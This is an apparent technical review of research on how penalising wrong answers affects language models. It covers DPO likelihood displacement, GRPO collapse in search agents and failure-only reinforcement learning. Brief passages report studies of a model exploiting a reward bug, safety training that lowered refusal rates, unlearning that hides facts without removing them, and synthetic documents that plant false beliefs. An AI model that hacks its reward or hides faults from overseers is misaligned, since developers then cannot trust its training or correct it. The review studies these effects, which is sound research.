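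Earlier researchers had attributed likelihood displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples, long answers or the preceding stage of fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues removed most of these complications. They asked language models to agree or disagree with statements in a single token, and in each run they trained a model with DPO on just one statement, with one preferred and one rejected token. The table gives the preferred token's probability before training and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs with different statements.

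| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "yes", another spelling of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "yeah", other spellings of "no" |
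| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "maybe", "no", "never", other spellings of "sure" |

When the two tokens had opposite meanings, the displacement was mostly harmless, because the model switched to a version of "yes" with different capitalization or a leading space. When the tokens had similar meanings, probability often shifted to the opposite answer. The effect also appeared in models that had skipped the earlier fine-tuning stage, so the earlier fine-tuning can't be the cause.

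Squeezing alone doesn't explain these results. For a one-token answer, the upward and downward pushes act at the same position. Each also shifts all the other logits in proportion to their tokens' probabilities, and these shifts cancel. If training adjusted the logits directly, DPO would raise the preferred token's logit, lower the rejected token's logit by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred token would always gain probability.

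Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how a language model computes its logits. The network summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, h, called a hidden state. Each token v also has a fixed-length list of numbers, W_v, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the dot product W_v · h. A DPO step moves h in the direction W_preferred − W_rejected, which changes the logit of every token whose unembedding has a component in that direction.

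An invented one-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. "Yes" is at −2, "No" at 2 and "Never" at 3, with larger numbers meaning stronger negation. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by 2 − 3 = −1, towards affirmation. This raises the logit of "Yes" by 2 and lowers the logits of "No" and "Never" by 2 and 3. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" can become the most likely answer. For example, starting probabilities of 0.10 for "Yes", 0.85 for "No" and 0.05 for "Never" become about 0.86, 0.13 and 0.003.

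The subtraction cancels what "No" and "Never" have in common and leaves only their difference, which here is that "No" is less negative. "Yes" is less negative still. In real models, W_v has thousands of dimensions and also changes during training, but Razin and colleagues found the same two causes in their analysis: the preferred and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings, and other tokens have unembeddings that point in the direction of the difference.

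For longer answers, the hidden states matter as well. Razin and colleagues measure the similarity of two answers with a score they call CHES:

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

H⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden states over the positions of the preferred answer, and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. A higher score means the two overlap more, and pairs with high scores contributed most to the displacement. Similarity measures based on shared words didn't identify these pairs accurately.

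In DPO, pushing down a near miss can also make the right answer less likely, because most of the push acts on features that both answers share. That same closeness makes near misses informative to a person or an ideal learner.

The damage can affect safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied with the requests. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this in their experiments, which supports the explanation.

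### What happens to longer answers

In answers of more than one token, the cancellation ends at the first token where the preferred and rejected answers differ. After that, the positive gradient acts on the rest of the preferred answer and the negative gradient on the rest of the rejected one. If the rejected answer comes from a fixed dataset, the model may already give many of its tokens a low probability, and squeezing is strongest on such tokens.

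Ren and Sutherland tested this on six small models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights. They drew 5,000 preference pairs from each of two standard datasets, fine-tuned on the preferred answers and then ran DPO. During training they also tracked the probabilities of texts that the models never trained on, including paraphrases of both answers and random strings of words.

Fine-tuning on the preferred answers steadily raised their log-probability. During DPO, every kind of answer Ren and Sutherland tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones, but the gap between preferred and rejected answers kept widening. Paraphrases of the preferred answers also lost probability more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected ones, so the models were learning something general about the preference.

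To find out where the probability had gone, they took the model's most probable next token at each position in the preferred answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. A rise of 50 multiplies a probability by about 5 × 10²¹. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers had raised the log-probability of those answers by only about 40, from −130 to −90.

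These top-ranked tokens may not form a good or even coherent answer, because the model predicts each one from a prefix of the preferred answer, not from the top-ranked tokens before it. Ren and Sutherland suggest that making these already likely tokens even more likely could explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training.

They also tried fine-tuning the model on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO. This made the rejected answers more probable, so penalising them should have caused less squeezing. The other answers did lose probability more slowly. Before DPO, two language models acting as judges preferred this model's answers to the ordinary model's only about 47% of the time. After four passes of DPO, they preferred them 69% and 60% of the time, although these figures fell to 67% and 54% after six. This partial success is good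 evidence that improbable negative examples cause some of the harm.

DPO itself weakens both pushes as the gap between the answers widens, because it multiplies them by β(1 − a), where a is the value of σ(...) in the loss. But with β at 0.1, they weaken slowly. The factor 1 − a starts at 0.5 and doesn't fall to 0.2 until the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of about a million.

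Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, found the same weakness in models that process both images and text. They argue that an answer to which the model already gives a very low probability adds almost nothing to the loss but can still produce a large and unhelpful gradient. On MMBench, a test of image understanding, ordinary DPO left a 72-billion-weight model's accuracy unchanged at 84.9%, while fine-tuning on good answers alone raised it to 86.2%. A version of DPO that pushes less against improbable answers reached 89.6%, but it also used a different preparatory stage, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weaker push. On one set of captioning tasks, ordinary DPO did better than fine-tuning on good answers alone.

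### Search agents that lose the ability to search

Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs should reduce these problems, because the model rarely generates text to which it assigns very low probability. But an output that is likely overall can still contain improbable tokens, and in long outputs, right and wrong attempts can easily share most of their steps.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, generates several attempts at each question and compares their rewards. Each attempt receives an advantage:

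advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

As with REINFORCE, every token in an attempt gets the same push, up if the advantage is positive and down if negative. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other six earn 0. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58.

Now suppose all eight begin with the same useful search query. Its tokens receive two pushes of +1.73 and six of −0.58, which add up to zero, so training doesn't reinforce the query even though it helped. If the queries differ slightly in wording, the pushes no longer cancel exactly, and the result depends on which are stronger and how much each one affects similar text.

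Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, studied this in models that learn to answer questions using a search engine. They tested four versions of Qwen2.5, with 3 or 7 billion weights. With ordinary GRPO, all four collapsed within 300 training steps, and their reward dropped to zero.

In the most closely analysed run, the collapse had three phases. At first, the reward rose while the probability of correct attempts hardly changed. From about step 60 to step 120, that probability fell slowly while the reward kept rising. After step 120, the probability fell sharply, the gradients became very large and training broke down. A developer who monitored only the reward would have seen improvement for most of this time.

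Wrong attempts increasingly began with good searches. By step 140, about 60% of them started with a query that retrieved the same documents as a correct attempt. Training therefore kept pushing down actions that it also needed to encourage. The probability of the first action eventually collapsed, and the model began to write random tokens instead of a search query.

According to Deng and colleagues' theory, a correct action can lose probability under two conditions: the wrong attempts are improbable, and the model represents them similarly to the correct ones. Search engines contribute to the first condition because they insert text the model didn't write, and after reading it the model assigns lower probabilities to its own actions. Once probabilities start to fall, the fall can reinforce itself, because the push against a token grows with 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. Between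 steps 120 and 140, a single update lowered the probability of correct attempts for more than half of the questions Deng and colleagues sampled.

To test this diagnosis, the researchers added a term to the loss that penalizes any fall in the probability of a correct attempt's actions. A weak version of the term delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and a version twenty times as strong prevented it. This is fairly convincing evidence that falling probabilities contribute to the collapse. But the term also restrains updates in general, so it might help even if the collapse has another cause. All four models also came from the same family.

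### Different effects early and late in training

The four-token example and Ren and Sutherland's proof describe a single training step. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to drawing conclusions about whole training runs from one step. They argue that a method like DPO also has a positive term, which may interact differently with the negative term as the model changes.

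They therefore measured the terms separately throughout training. They first trained a model to the end and recorded its answers to a set of new questions. They then went back to earlier checkpoints and calculated

score = ∇L_end · ∇L_term

L_end is the loss on those final answers, and L_term is the positive or negative part of the training loss. A positive score means that a small step on that term would make the final answers more likely, and a negative score means it would make them less likely. The score doesn't measure whether the final answers are good.

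When Wang and colleagues trained models on penalties alone, to make them forget certain facts, the score stayed positive. Penalizing an answer can therefore lead a model consistently towards particular answers, and in some tasks those answers are right. In DPO, the positive term produced most of this effect on questions like those in the training data, and the negative term did not clearly contribute.

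For questions from another dataset, however, the positive term moved the model towards its final answers early in training, and the negative term moved it away. Later these effects reversed. Wang and colleagues found this reversal in two models from different families, and suggest that the negative term may help DPO generalise to unfamiliar questions.

When Wang and colleagues left out the negative term early in training, the models' answers won fewer comparisons than those of models trained with both terms. Removing the positive term late in training, when it was the one pulling away from the final answers, also made the results worse. Each term apparently restrains the other while the other is leading, so the negative term is still useful early on, even though it seems to provide direction mainly late in training and on unfamiliar questions.

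In GRPO and a related method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), attempts with positive advantages moved the model towards its final answers throughout, and attempts with negative advantages moved it away. Wang and colleagues interpret the negative term in these methods as a way to keep the model trying alternatives, although their measurements don't establish that the alternatives are better.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of the loss and the source of the feedback may matter more to this difference than whether the failures are the model's own outputs, as they are in PPO and GRPO. When they ran a version of DPO that generated new pairs from the current model before every update, its two terms still exchanged roles partway through.

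## When does penalising wrong answers alone improve a model?

Some problems in mathematics and programming have answers that a program can check. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model writes several attempts at such a problem. The checker scores each attempt +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and training, often with PPO or GRPO, raises the average score. Nobody has to write solutions or rank answers, and a fixed checker is harder for the model to exploit than a reward model.

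Since every attempt is either right or wrong, a developer can train on only one group. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested each group separately in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Penalising wrong attempts alone improved a model's mathematics almost as much as training on both groups.

Their results depend on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right, averaged over a test set. If a model writes n attempts at a problem and c of them are right, the estimate is

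pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong attempts. With four attempts, one of them right, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems. Pass@256 is closer to measuring how many problems the model can solve at all, because a model that solves a given problem in only 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256 if the model becomes reliable on some problems but stops finding its rare solutions to others.

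### Training on failures only

Zhu and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-weight model already specialised for mathematics. They trained it on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight attempts per problem. They then tested it on other MATH problems and on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 and AMC23.

| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
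|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| right attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| both, with PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| both, right attempts weighted at 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training on wrong attempts alone achieved 93% of PPO's gain in pass@1 and kept the base model's coverage. Training on right attempts alone reduced coverage so much that the base model did better at four or more attempts. The AIME results point the same way but are much weaker evidence, because the set has only 30 problems and the rise from 46.7% to 53.3% is a difference of two problems.

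The variant in the last row keeps the full penalty for wrong attempts but gives right ones only a tenth of the usual weight. It matched PPO's pass@1 on MATH and had or tied for the best score on AIME 2025 at every k above 1. The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the PPO and GRPO runs included a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Zhu and colleagues left that penalty out of the one-sided methods because those methods worked better without it.

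A second model, Qwen3-4B, can answer directly or after long "thinking". With thinking, it solved 94.5% of MATH problems at the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it with thinking turned off, and after training on wrong attempts alone it reached 94.0%, about the same as GRPO's 93.9%. Training on right attempts alone didn't improve it and made its results on MATH and AMC23 worse. Penalties were enough to bring out an ability the model evidently already had.

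### Where the probability goes

Zhu and colleagues explain their result with the gradient of a token's probability, where the previous section used the gradient of its log-probability. For a token y in a wrong attempt, with probability p_y, the step is

z_y ← z_y − η p_y (1 − p_y)

z_j ← z_j + η p_y p_j, for every other token j

This is the log-probability step multiplied by p_y, so penalising a rare failure hardly changes the model. In the earlier four-token example, penalising the token with probability 0.02 now raises the leading token's probability by about 0.003 instead of 0.106, and the squeezing effect almost disappears.

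Tokens with a probability near 1 don't move much either, because of the factor 1 − p_y. If the model writes "The answer is salt water" and gives each of the first three words a probability of 0.99, each gets a push of about 0.01. The word "salt", with a probability of 0.44, gets a push of 0.25. So the penalty leaves grammar and common phrases largely intact. As before, the other logits rise most for the alternatives that were already most probable. A bonus for spreading probability evenly would also preserve variety, but Zhu and colleagues point out that it would raise implausible tokens and lower high-probability ones even when they are right.

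The loss in the paper's appendix is slightly different because it uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. This ratio starts at 1, where its gradient equals the log-probability gradient, so a rare failure is penalised at nearly full strength when it occurs. The missing factor of p_y comes from how rarely the model writes such a token, so the formula describes the average over many attempts, and only if the current model wrote them.

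Under these formulas, one method raises the total probability of right answers, and the other lowers the total probability of wrong ones. Because these totals add up to one, both methods would make the same updates if they had unlimited attempts per problem. The difference in their results must come from training on a few attempts at a time.

Suppose a model always solves a certain problem but knows several solutions. Training on right attempts reinforces whichever solutions happen to come up and makes the others less likely, until one dominates by chance. Training on wrong attempts changes nothing, because there are none. Measurements of entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options, fit this explanation. Entropy fell quickly in training on right attempts but stayed close to the base model's level in training on wrong ones.

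### When the penalty leads to the right answer

Penalising wrong answers alone improves a model only if the base model already gives the right answer a reasonable probability. Suppose training adjusts the logits directly and penalises a wrong answer each time the model writes it. If the right answer has probability q, its logit rises at an average rate of q(1 − q). This rate is 0.25 when q is 0.5, about 0.07 when q is 0.08, and 0.0001 when q is 0.0001. The last rate is 2,500 times slower than the first.

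Qwen2.5-Math-7B was well suited to this method because, before this training, it could solve 96.9% of the MATH test problems within 256 attempts. The figure was still 96.9% after training that only penalised wrong attempts, so the penalties made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve. Zhu and colleagues likewise describe the method as refining existing knowledge.

The checker must also be accurate. If it rejects a correct answer because of unusual notation, the model is penalised every time it writes that answer. With reward models, developers usually compare each score with the batch average. Zhu and colleagues note that the same answer can then count as positive in a weak batch and negative in a strong one.

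Finally, the failures should come from the current model, because a fixed file would keep pushing against mistakes it no longer makes.

Even with all of this in place, performance declined noticeably when Zhu and colleagues trained on wrong attempts alone for hundreds of gradient steps, as they report in their appendix. The variant with right attempts weighted at 0.1 didn't have this problem, so long runs seem to need a small amount of positive feedback. *AGPO* (2026) attributes the possible instability to the lack of right answers for comparison, which makes the updates noisier. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on failures might serve as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning. They also caution that they tested mainly Qwen models, which are known to be strong at reasoning, and only right-or-wrong rewards.

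### Problems that interfere with each other

When a model is penalised for a wrong answer, its next most likely answer may also be wrong. In the four-token example, penalising the leading token raised the runner-up's probability the most. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, argue that negative gradients therefore favour answers the model was already likely to give, whether or not they are right.

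They trained models from the Qwen and Llama families with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. In the run they analysed most closely, pass@1 kept rising, but average pass@256 over four test sets fell below the base model's after about 300 steps.

To find out why, they had the base model write four solutions to each of a set of training problems and tracked the correct ones, which became steadily less likely during training. The researchers call this negative interference. All problems share the same weights, so learning to solve one can make correct solutions to another less likely. Across earlier and later versions of the model, more interference went with larger losses in pass@128. This is good evidence that the two are connected, but a correlation can't show that interference causes the loss.

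Problems that the model often solves provide most of the useful feedback. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero, so the problem contributes nothing. Training therefore strengthens methods that suit the easier problems, and interference makes the model more likely to use those methods on the other problems too.

This went wrong on a test set called Minerva. Qwen2.5-Math solves some problems by writing code and others in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, but code was more accurate on Minerva. During training the model gradually stopped using code, even on Minerva. After GRPO, the version with 7 billion weights solved 29.4% of Minerva problems at the first attempt, up from 11.6%, but its pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

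These experiments used right and wrong attempts together, so they don't contradict Zhu and colleagues, who also found that GRPO reduced coverage on MATH. But they weaken the assumption that probability taken from a failure will shift to useful answers. *ResRL* (2026) raises a concern familiar from DPO, that right and wrong answers overlap in content.

To remedy this, Nguyen, La and colleagues trained only on problems where the model's most probable answer was wrong, and added a term that keeps the base model's own outputs likely. Pass@256 on Minerva then rose to 71.7%, with pass@1 at 30.4%. A developer can therefore protect coverage without giving up positive feedback.

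### Other models and harder problems

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the one-sided training on three models and compared it with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO that uses both correct and wrong attempts.

- Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with either kind alone, but less than with both. Training on wrong attempts kept pass@32 only about level with DAPO's.
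- Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model, made no steady progress on wrong attempts alone and sometimes wrote garbled text. On right attempts alone, it learned to guess answers without working them out.
- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason from a stronger model's outputs, became worse with either kind alone.

Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text to repeated penalties that keep moving probability away from likely tokens until the model produces irrelevant ones. Their set-up may have made this worse. They split each batch into 16 updates, while Zhu and colleagues used four, so by the last updates their model had changed more since it wrote the attempts. The software that generates the attempts and the software that trains on them can also assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, so failures that are nominally on-policy can be slightly off-policy.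 Tang and colleagues found that training on failures widened this discrepancy.

Giving the penalty more weight while keeping some positive feedback worked better. Tang and colleagues found that Zhu and colleagues' weighted variant beat GRPO on all three models, by 2.0 to 2.8 points averaged over five benchmarks. In their own tests of different weights, the best setting gave right attempts half the weight of wrong ones.

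Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, got a much worse result with the weighted variant. They again used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but trained it on problems where its initial success rate was below 20%, and weighted right attempts at 0.5 because the problems were so hard. On AIME 2025, the trained model solved 2.5% of problems at the first attempt, compared with 13.5% after GRPO and 3.1% for the base model. On AIME 2024, its pass@256 was 56.7%, down from the base model's 73.3%.

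The two groups drew their training problems from the same collection, so problem difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Tang and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, whereas Zhu, Liu and colleagues reported the checkpoint at step 200. Both results could be right if training dominated by penalties helps the model at first and harms it later, but neither paper tests this explanation.

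Zhu, Liu and colleagues also tested penalties on problems where all eight attempts failed, which ordinary GRPO ignores. Their graded version penalised an attempt more if the model's uncertainty was concentrated near the beginning, where it might still have taken another route. This raised pass@256 on AIME 2024 to 80.0%, from 70.0% with GRPO, though results on a Llama model were mixed. When every failure instead received the same advantage of −1, pass@256 was 17 to 30 points lower than with graded penalties, depending on the test set, and apparently well below GRPO's. *Know What You Know* (2026) also starts from −1 when every attempt fails, then adjusts each penalty according to the model's uncertainty.

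### Are errors easier to specify than good answers?

Cheng treats Zhu and colleagues' result as evidence for the argument that prohibitions are easier to state in full than preferences. That argument depends on errors being finite in number and checkable one at a time.

Mathematics is an awkward example for this argument because a problem has unlimited wrong answers, and the checker detects them only by comparing them with the right answer. The negative label therefore comes from a complete positive specification. Factual errors are also unlimited, since every true statement has countless false versions. A developer can list broad types of error, such as "false" or "dangerous", but the list doesn't identify the individual cases.

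Cheng's argument is stronger for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and a model trained on their preferences can learn to agree. Asking people "what is wrong with this answer?" may direct their attention to facts. But people who favour agreement may also mark down answers that contradict them, and their rejections would then carry the same bias.

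Cheng predicts that more capable models write shorter, denser answers because they have learned more about what to leave out. Tang and colleagues found that training on failures made answers longer, while training on successes made them shorter. This doesn't test Cheng's prediction directly, because the prediction compares models of different ability, but it goes against the proposed mechanism, that penalties teach a model to be concise.

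Open-ended questions are a harder test because an answer, such as "I don't know what malaria is", can be poor without breaking any rule. A judge has to know what a good reply would include to notice what is missing.

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, studied medical questions of this kind with Qwen3-8B. They scored each answer on its format, its similarity to a reference answer, and a language model's judgement of its reasoning. An answer counted as negative if it scored below the average for its question. On one test set, called CMD, they obtained these results:

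| Training | Word overlap with reference | Quality as judged by a model |
|---|---|---|
| above-average answers only | 0.147 | 0.783 |
| below-average answers only | 0.194 | 0.544 |
| both, with GRPO | 0.186 | 0.649 |

Training on below-average answers gave the most overlap with the reference answers but the lowest judged quality. On the other test set, RJUA, the quality gap was much smaller (0.702 against 0.738). These results are evidence against relying on penalties alone for such questions, but they don't test Cheng's proposal exactly, because "below average" is a ranking. Even when every answer to a question is good, some count as negative.

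Zeng and colleagues also tried different weights and found that giving negatives about five times the weight of positives worked best. But the scores for that comparison measure only similarity to the reference answers, on which training on negatives alone already did well. They don't show whether the same weighting would produce better medical advice.

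## Can a model learn the failure it is being taught to avoid?

Suppose a developer wants a language model to avoid one particular password. The password looks like any other random string, so the model can give it an unusually low probability only if its weights store something that distinguishes it from the rest. In effect, the model has to memorise the password to avoid it. A different prompt or later training can then make the password more likely by drawing on the same stored information.

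A model can learn to avoid many failures without memorising them. If every unwanted output contains the same swear word, the model can lower the probability of that word. When failures look just like acceptable outputs, the model has to memorise them to single them out.

The risk also depends on whether the failure appears as penalised text, as training text with a warning, or as a prohibition in the model's prompt.

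### Penalised text

*Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (Roger, 2023) tested whether a model could make use of text that training had only ever penalised. The concern came from adversarial training, where a model might find a bug in its developer's code and exploit it to get a higher reward. A developer who doesn't know how to fix the bug might give that attempt the lowest possible reward. The model might then memorise the bug in order to avoid it, and later write code containing the same bug in another context.

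Roger used passwords in place of bugs. Each was 16 tokens long, drawn from a set of 26 tokens, so a model that has memorised nothing gives each correct token a probability of 1/26, or 3.8%. The main experiments used Pythia-160M, a small open model with 160 million weights, and had three phases:

1. The model learned to write random passwords after the word "regular".
2. DPO trained it to prefer random passwords to 2,560 specific ones, again after "regular". Each penalised password appeared 60 times in the training data.
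3. The model learned to write 95% of the penalised passwords after the word "reverse", while the training from the first two phases continued.

The other 5%, or 128 passwords, appeared only as rejected answers and never after "reverse". The experiment tested whether the model would still make them more likely than chance after "reverse".

A simplified calculation shows how it could. Suppose the model has memorised the next token of a password and adds a number c to that token's logit, leaving the other 25 logits at zero. The token's probability is then

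p = exp(c) / (exp(c) + 25)

The probability is 0.03% with c at −5 and 86% with c at +5. The memory is the same in both cases, and only the sign of c differs. A model that learns to reverse the sign for most penalised passwords might reverse it for all of them.

This happened to a small extent. At its highest point in the third phase, the probability of the held-out passwords was on average 13% above chance per token, or about 4.3% instead of 3.8%. In the simplified calculation, c would be only about 0.13. The effect was consistent over eight runs with different passwords, and Roger estimates that the probability of getting such a result by chance is below 0.0003. Picking the highest point could exaggerate the result, but new random passwords measured the same way stayed slightly below chance.

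The word "generate" in the paper's title overstates the result, though, because the model would practically never write a complete held-out password. A 13% increase in each token's probability makes a whole password about seven times as likely, but the starting probability is about one in 4 × 10²².

To get the effect, Roger also had to use different prefixes for avoiding passwords and for writing them, and freeze the second half of the network during the second phase. Freezing forced the model to store the passwords in earlier layers, where later layers could use them either to avoid the passwords or to write them. Without the prefixes or the freezing, the held-out passwords stayed at chance. The effect appeared only in some Pythia models, and only when less than a quarter of the penalised passwords were held out, so the model had to learn to write most of the penalised text before it began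 to favour the rest.

The experiment therefore shows that penalised text can reappear, but not how often it does so in ordinary training. Roger distinguishes this from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. A model could usually write such content before the safety training, so a jailbreak doesn't show that it learned anything from the penalties.

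In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) later studied that more common situation, in which the model already has the information. They tested "unlearning" methods, which developers use to make a model forget facts. One method directly lowers the probability of text that contains the facts, while others disturb the model's internal activations or train it on wrong answers. The methods generally reduced accuracy on the unwanted facts. But further training that did not include the tested facts restored at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training, so most of the information was still in the weights. Penalising the visible sign of a fault can likewise hide the fault without removing it.

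These facts came from pretraining. When Deeb and Roger used invented birthdays that the model had recently learned through fine-tuning, the recovery rate fell below 35% for two of the three methods. Penalties can therefore work better against something the model has only just learned, although the comparison rests on a single set of invented facts. The comparison also doesn't test Roger's original concern, because the model learned the birthdays from positive training before the unlearning began.

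### Text with a warning

Next-token training treats a warning in a document as more text to predict, even though a person might see it as a penalty. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested this with insecure computer code. Some training examples presented the code as correct. Others wrapped it in warnings such as "DO NOT USE", "BAD PRACTICE" and "INSECURE", as a textbook might. Enkhbayar mixed each set with clean code, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on it, then asked the model for new programs, such as database queries and login systems, without requesting insecure code.

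| Fine-tuning data | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with warning text |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16.7% | 0% |
| insecure code without warnings | 83.3% | 0% |
| insecure code with warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| descriptions of security flaws, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| indirect references in fiction and news | 23.3% | 0% |
| secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

The warnings hardly reduced how often the model wrote insecure code. But every output from the model trained on warnings also contained a warning, including the outputs whose code was secure. If W stands for a warning and F for the flawed code, the overall rate of flawed code is

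p(F) = p(W) · p(F | W) + p(no W) · p(F | no W)

Here p(W) was 1, so the 76.7% is the rate of flawed code when the model writes a warning. The experiment doesn't measure the last term, the rate of flawed code when the model writes no warning. It shows that the model learned to copy the whole pattern, including the warning, in response to ordinary requests. That is still a failure for a developer, but it is easier to detect than insecure code without a warning. The result is also compatible with evidence that labeling failures during fine-tuning can help if the developer later asks for the unlabeled or approved kind of output.

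The comparison between marked and unmarked data is also imprecise. Enkhbayar calls the two rates statistically indistinguishable but doesn't give the number of outputs. All six rates for insecure code are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30 outputs per condition. The difference between 83.3% and 76.7% would then be two outputs. A sample of that size couldn't rule out that the warnings reduced the rate by 20 percentage points. The rise from 16.7% to 76.7% is much too large to be sampling error.

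Enkhbayar attributes the result to overlapping representations. The evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into separate features. One feature associated with code execution was strongly active when a model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and weakly active when it wrote secure code. But the feature may simply respond to insecure code, which was present with and without the warning, so its activity doesn't show that the model couldn't distinguish a warning from an endorsement. This analysis also used a different model, Gemma-2-2B.

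Most attempts to correct the behaviour after training failed. Enkhbayar tried 15 system prompts. Telling the model to write secure code, act as a security expert or reason about security first didn't help. Telling it that security didn't matter raised the rate of insecure code from 7% to 20%, and telling it that its training might be compromised reduced the rate to zero. The starting rate of 7% would have left the other prompts little room to show an improvement, and the paper doesn't explain why it was so much lower than 76.7%.

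Setting four suspicious features to zero while the model wrote its answers also failed, leaving the rate at 88%. Fine-tuning with those features held at zero lowered the rate to 0%, with a loss of general coding ability that Enkhbayar calls modest. This suggests that the model had several ways of producing the same code, and that changing the weights blocked more of them than switching off a few features alone.

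All this comes from one preprint by a single author, on models with at most three billion weights and only one type of content. Slocum, Minder and colleagues provide some independent but indirect evidence from a much larger model in *Believe It or Not* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, on invented documents supporting false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The model then applied the baking claim in related tasks, such as writing software for an oven.

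Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to attribute the claims to well-known institutions, fictional ones or nobody. The attribution made little difference to how far the model adopted the claims. The model evidently learned more from the claims themselves than from their source, which fits Enkhbayar's explanation. But documents without a credible source still presented the claims as true, so removing the source is a much weaker change than adding "this is false". Earlier work that Slocum and colleagues cite also suggests that models can learn to rely more on documents that look trustworthy.

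Their results give less support to the one prompt that worked for Enkhbayar. Slocum and colleagues told their model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. It still repeated most of the false claims almost as often as before, except for some that contradicted basic knowledge. A prompt about compromised training may work for insecure code because the model has also seen much secure code and can still write it.

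### Prohibitions in the prompt

A prohibition in a prompt, such as "do not use the word Paris", involves no training, and the model can usually produce the word already. The instruction has to lower the word's probability, but mentioning a word in a prompt can raise it.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this with 2,500 prompts that each had one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is ___". The prompts included facts, idioms, everyday knowledge and more fanciful sentences. Rana told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer with one word other than the obvious one, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. Rana then grouped the prompts by what the paper calls semantic pressure, the probability that the model gives the forbidden word when it isn't forbidden.

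| Probability without the prohibition | Prompts | Answers that used the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21.4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 21.9% |
| 0.8 and above | 903 | 43.9% |

Overall, the model used the forbidden word in about 23% of its answers. Prohibitions failed most often when the word was the most natural answer. Even so, they roughly halved the word's use in the group where its probability without the prohibition was at least 0.8.

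The task is also more restrictive than most real prohibitions. "Paris" is the only correct one-word answer to the question about France, so obeying the instruction means giving a wrong answer. By contrast, a chatbot asked to avoid the word "delve" still has plenty of good alternatives.

Rana also measured suppression, which is how much the prohibition lowered the word's probability. A fall from 0.90 to 0.20, for example, is a suppression of 0.70. Among prompts with similar pressure, average suppression was 0.63 lower in failures, where the model's most probable answer used the word, than in successes. Rana acknowledges that part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, because the model can only fail if the word's probability remains high. But a gap this large suggests that the prohibition often worked almost completely or hardly at all.

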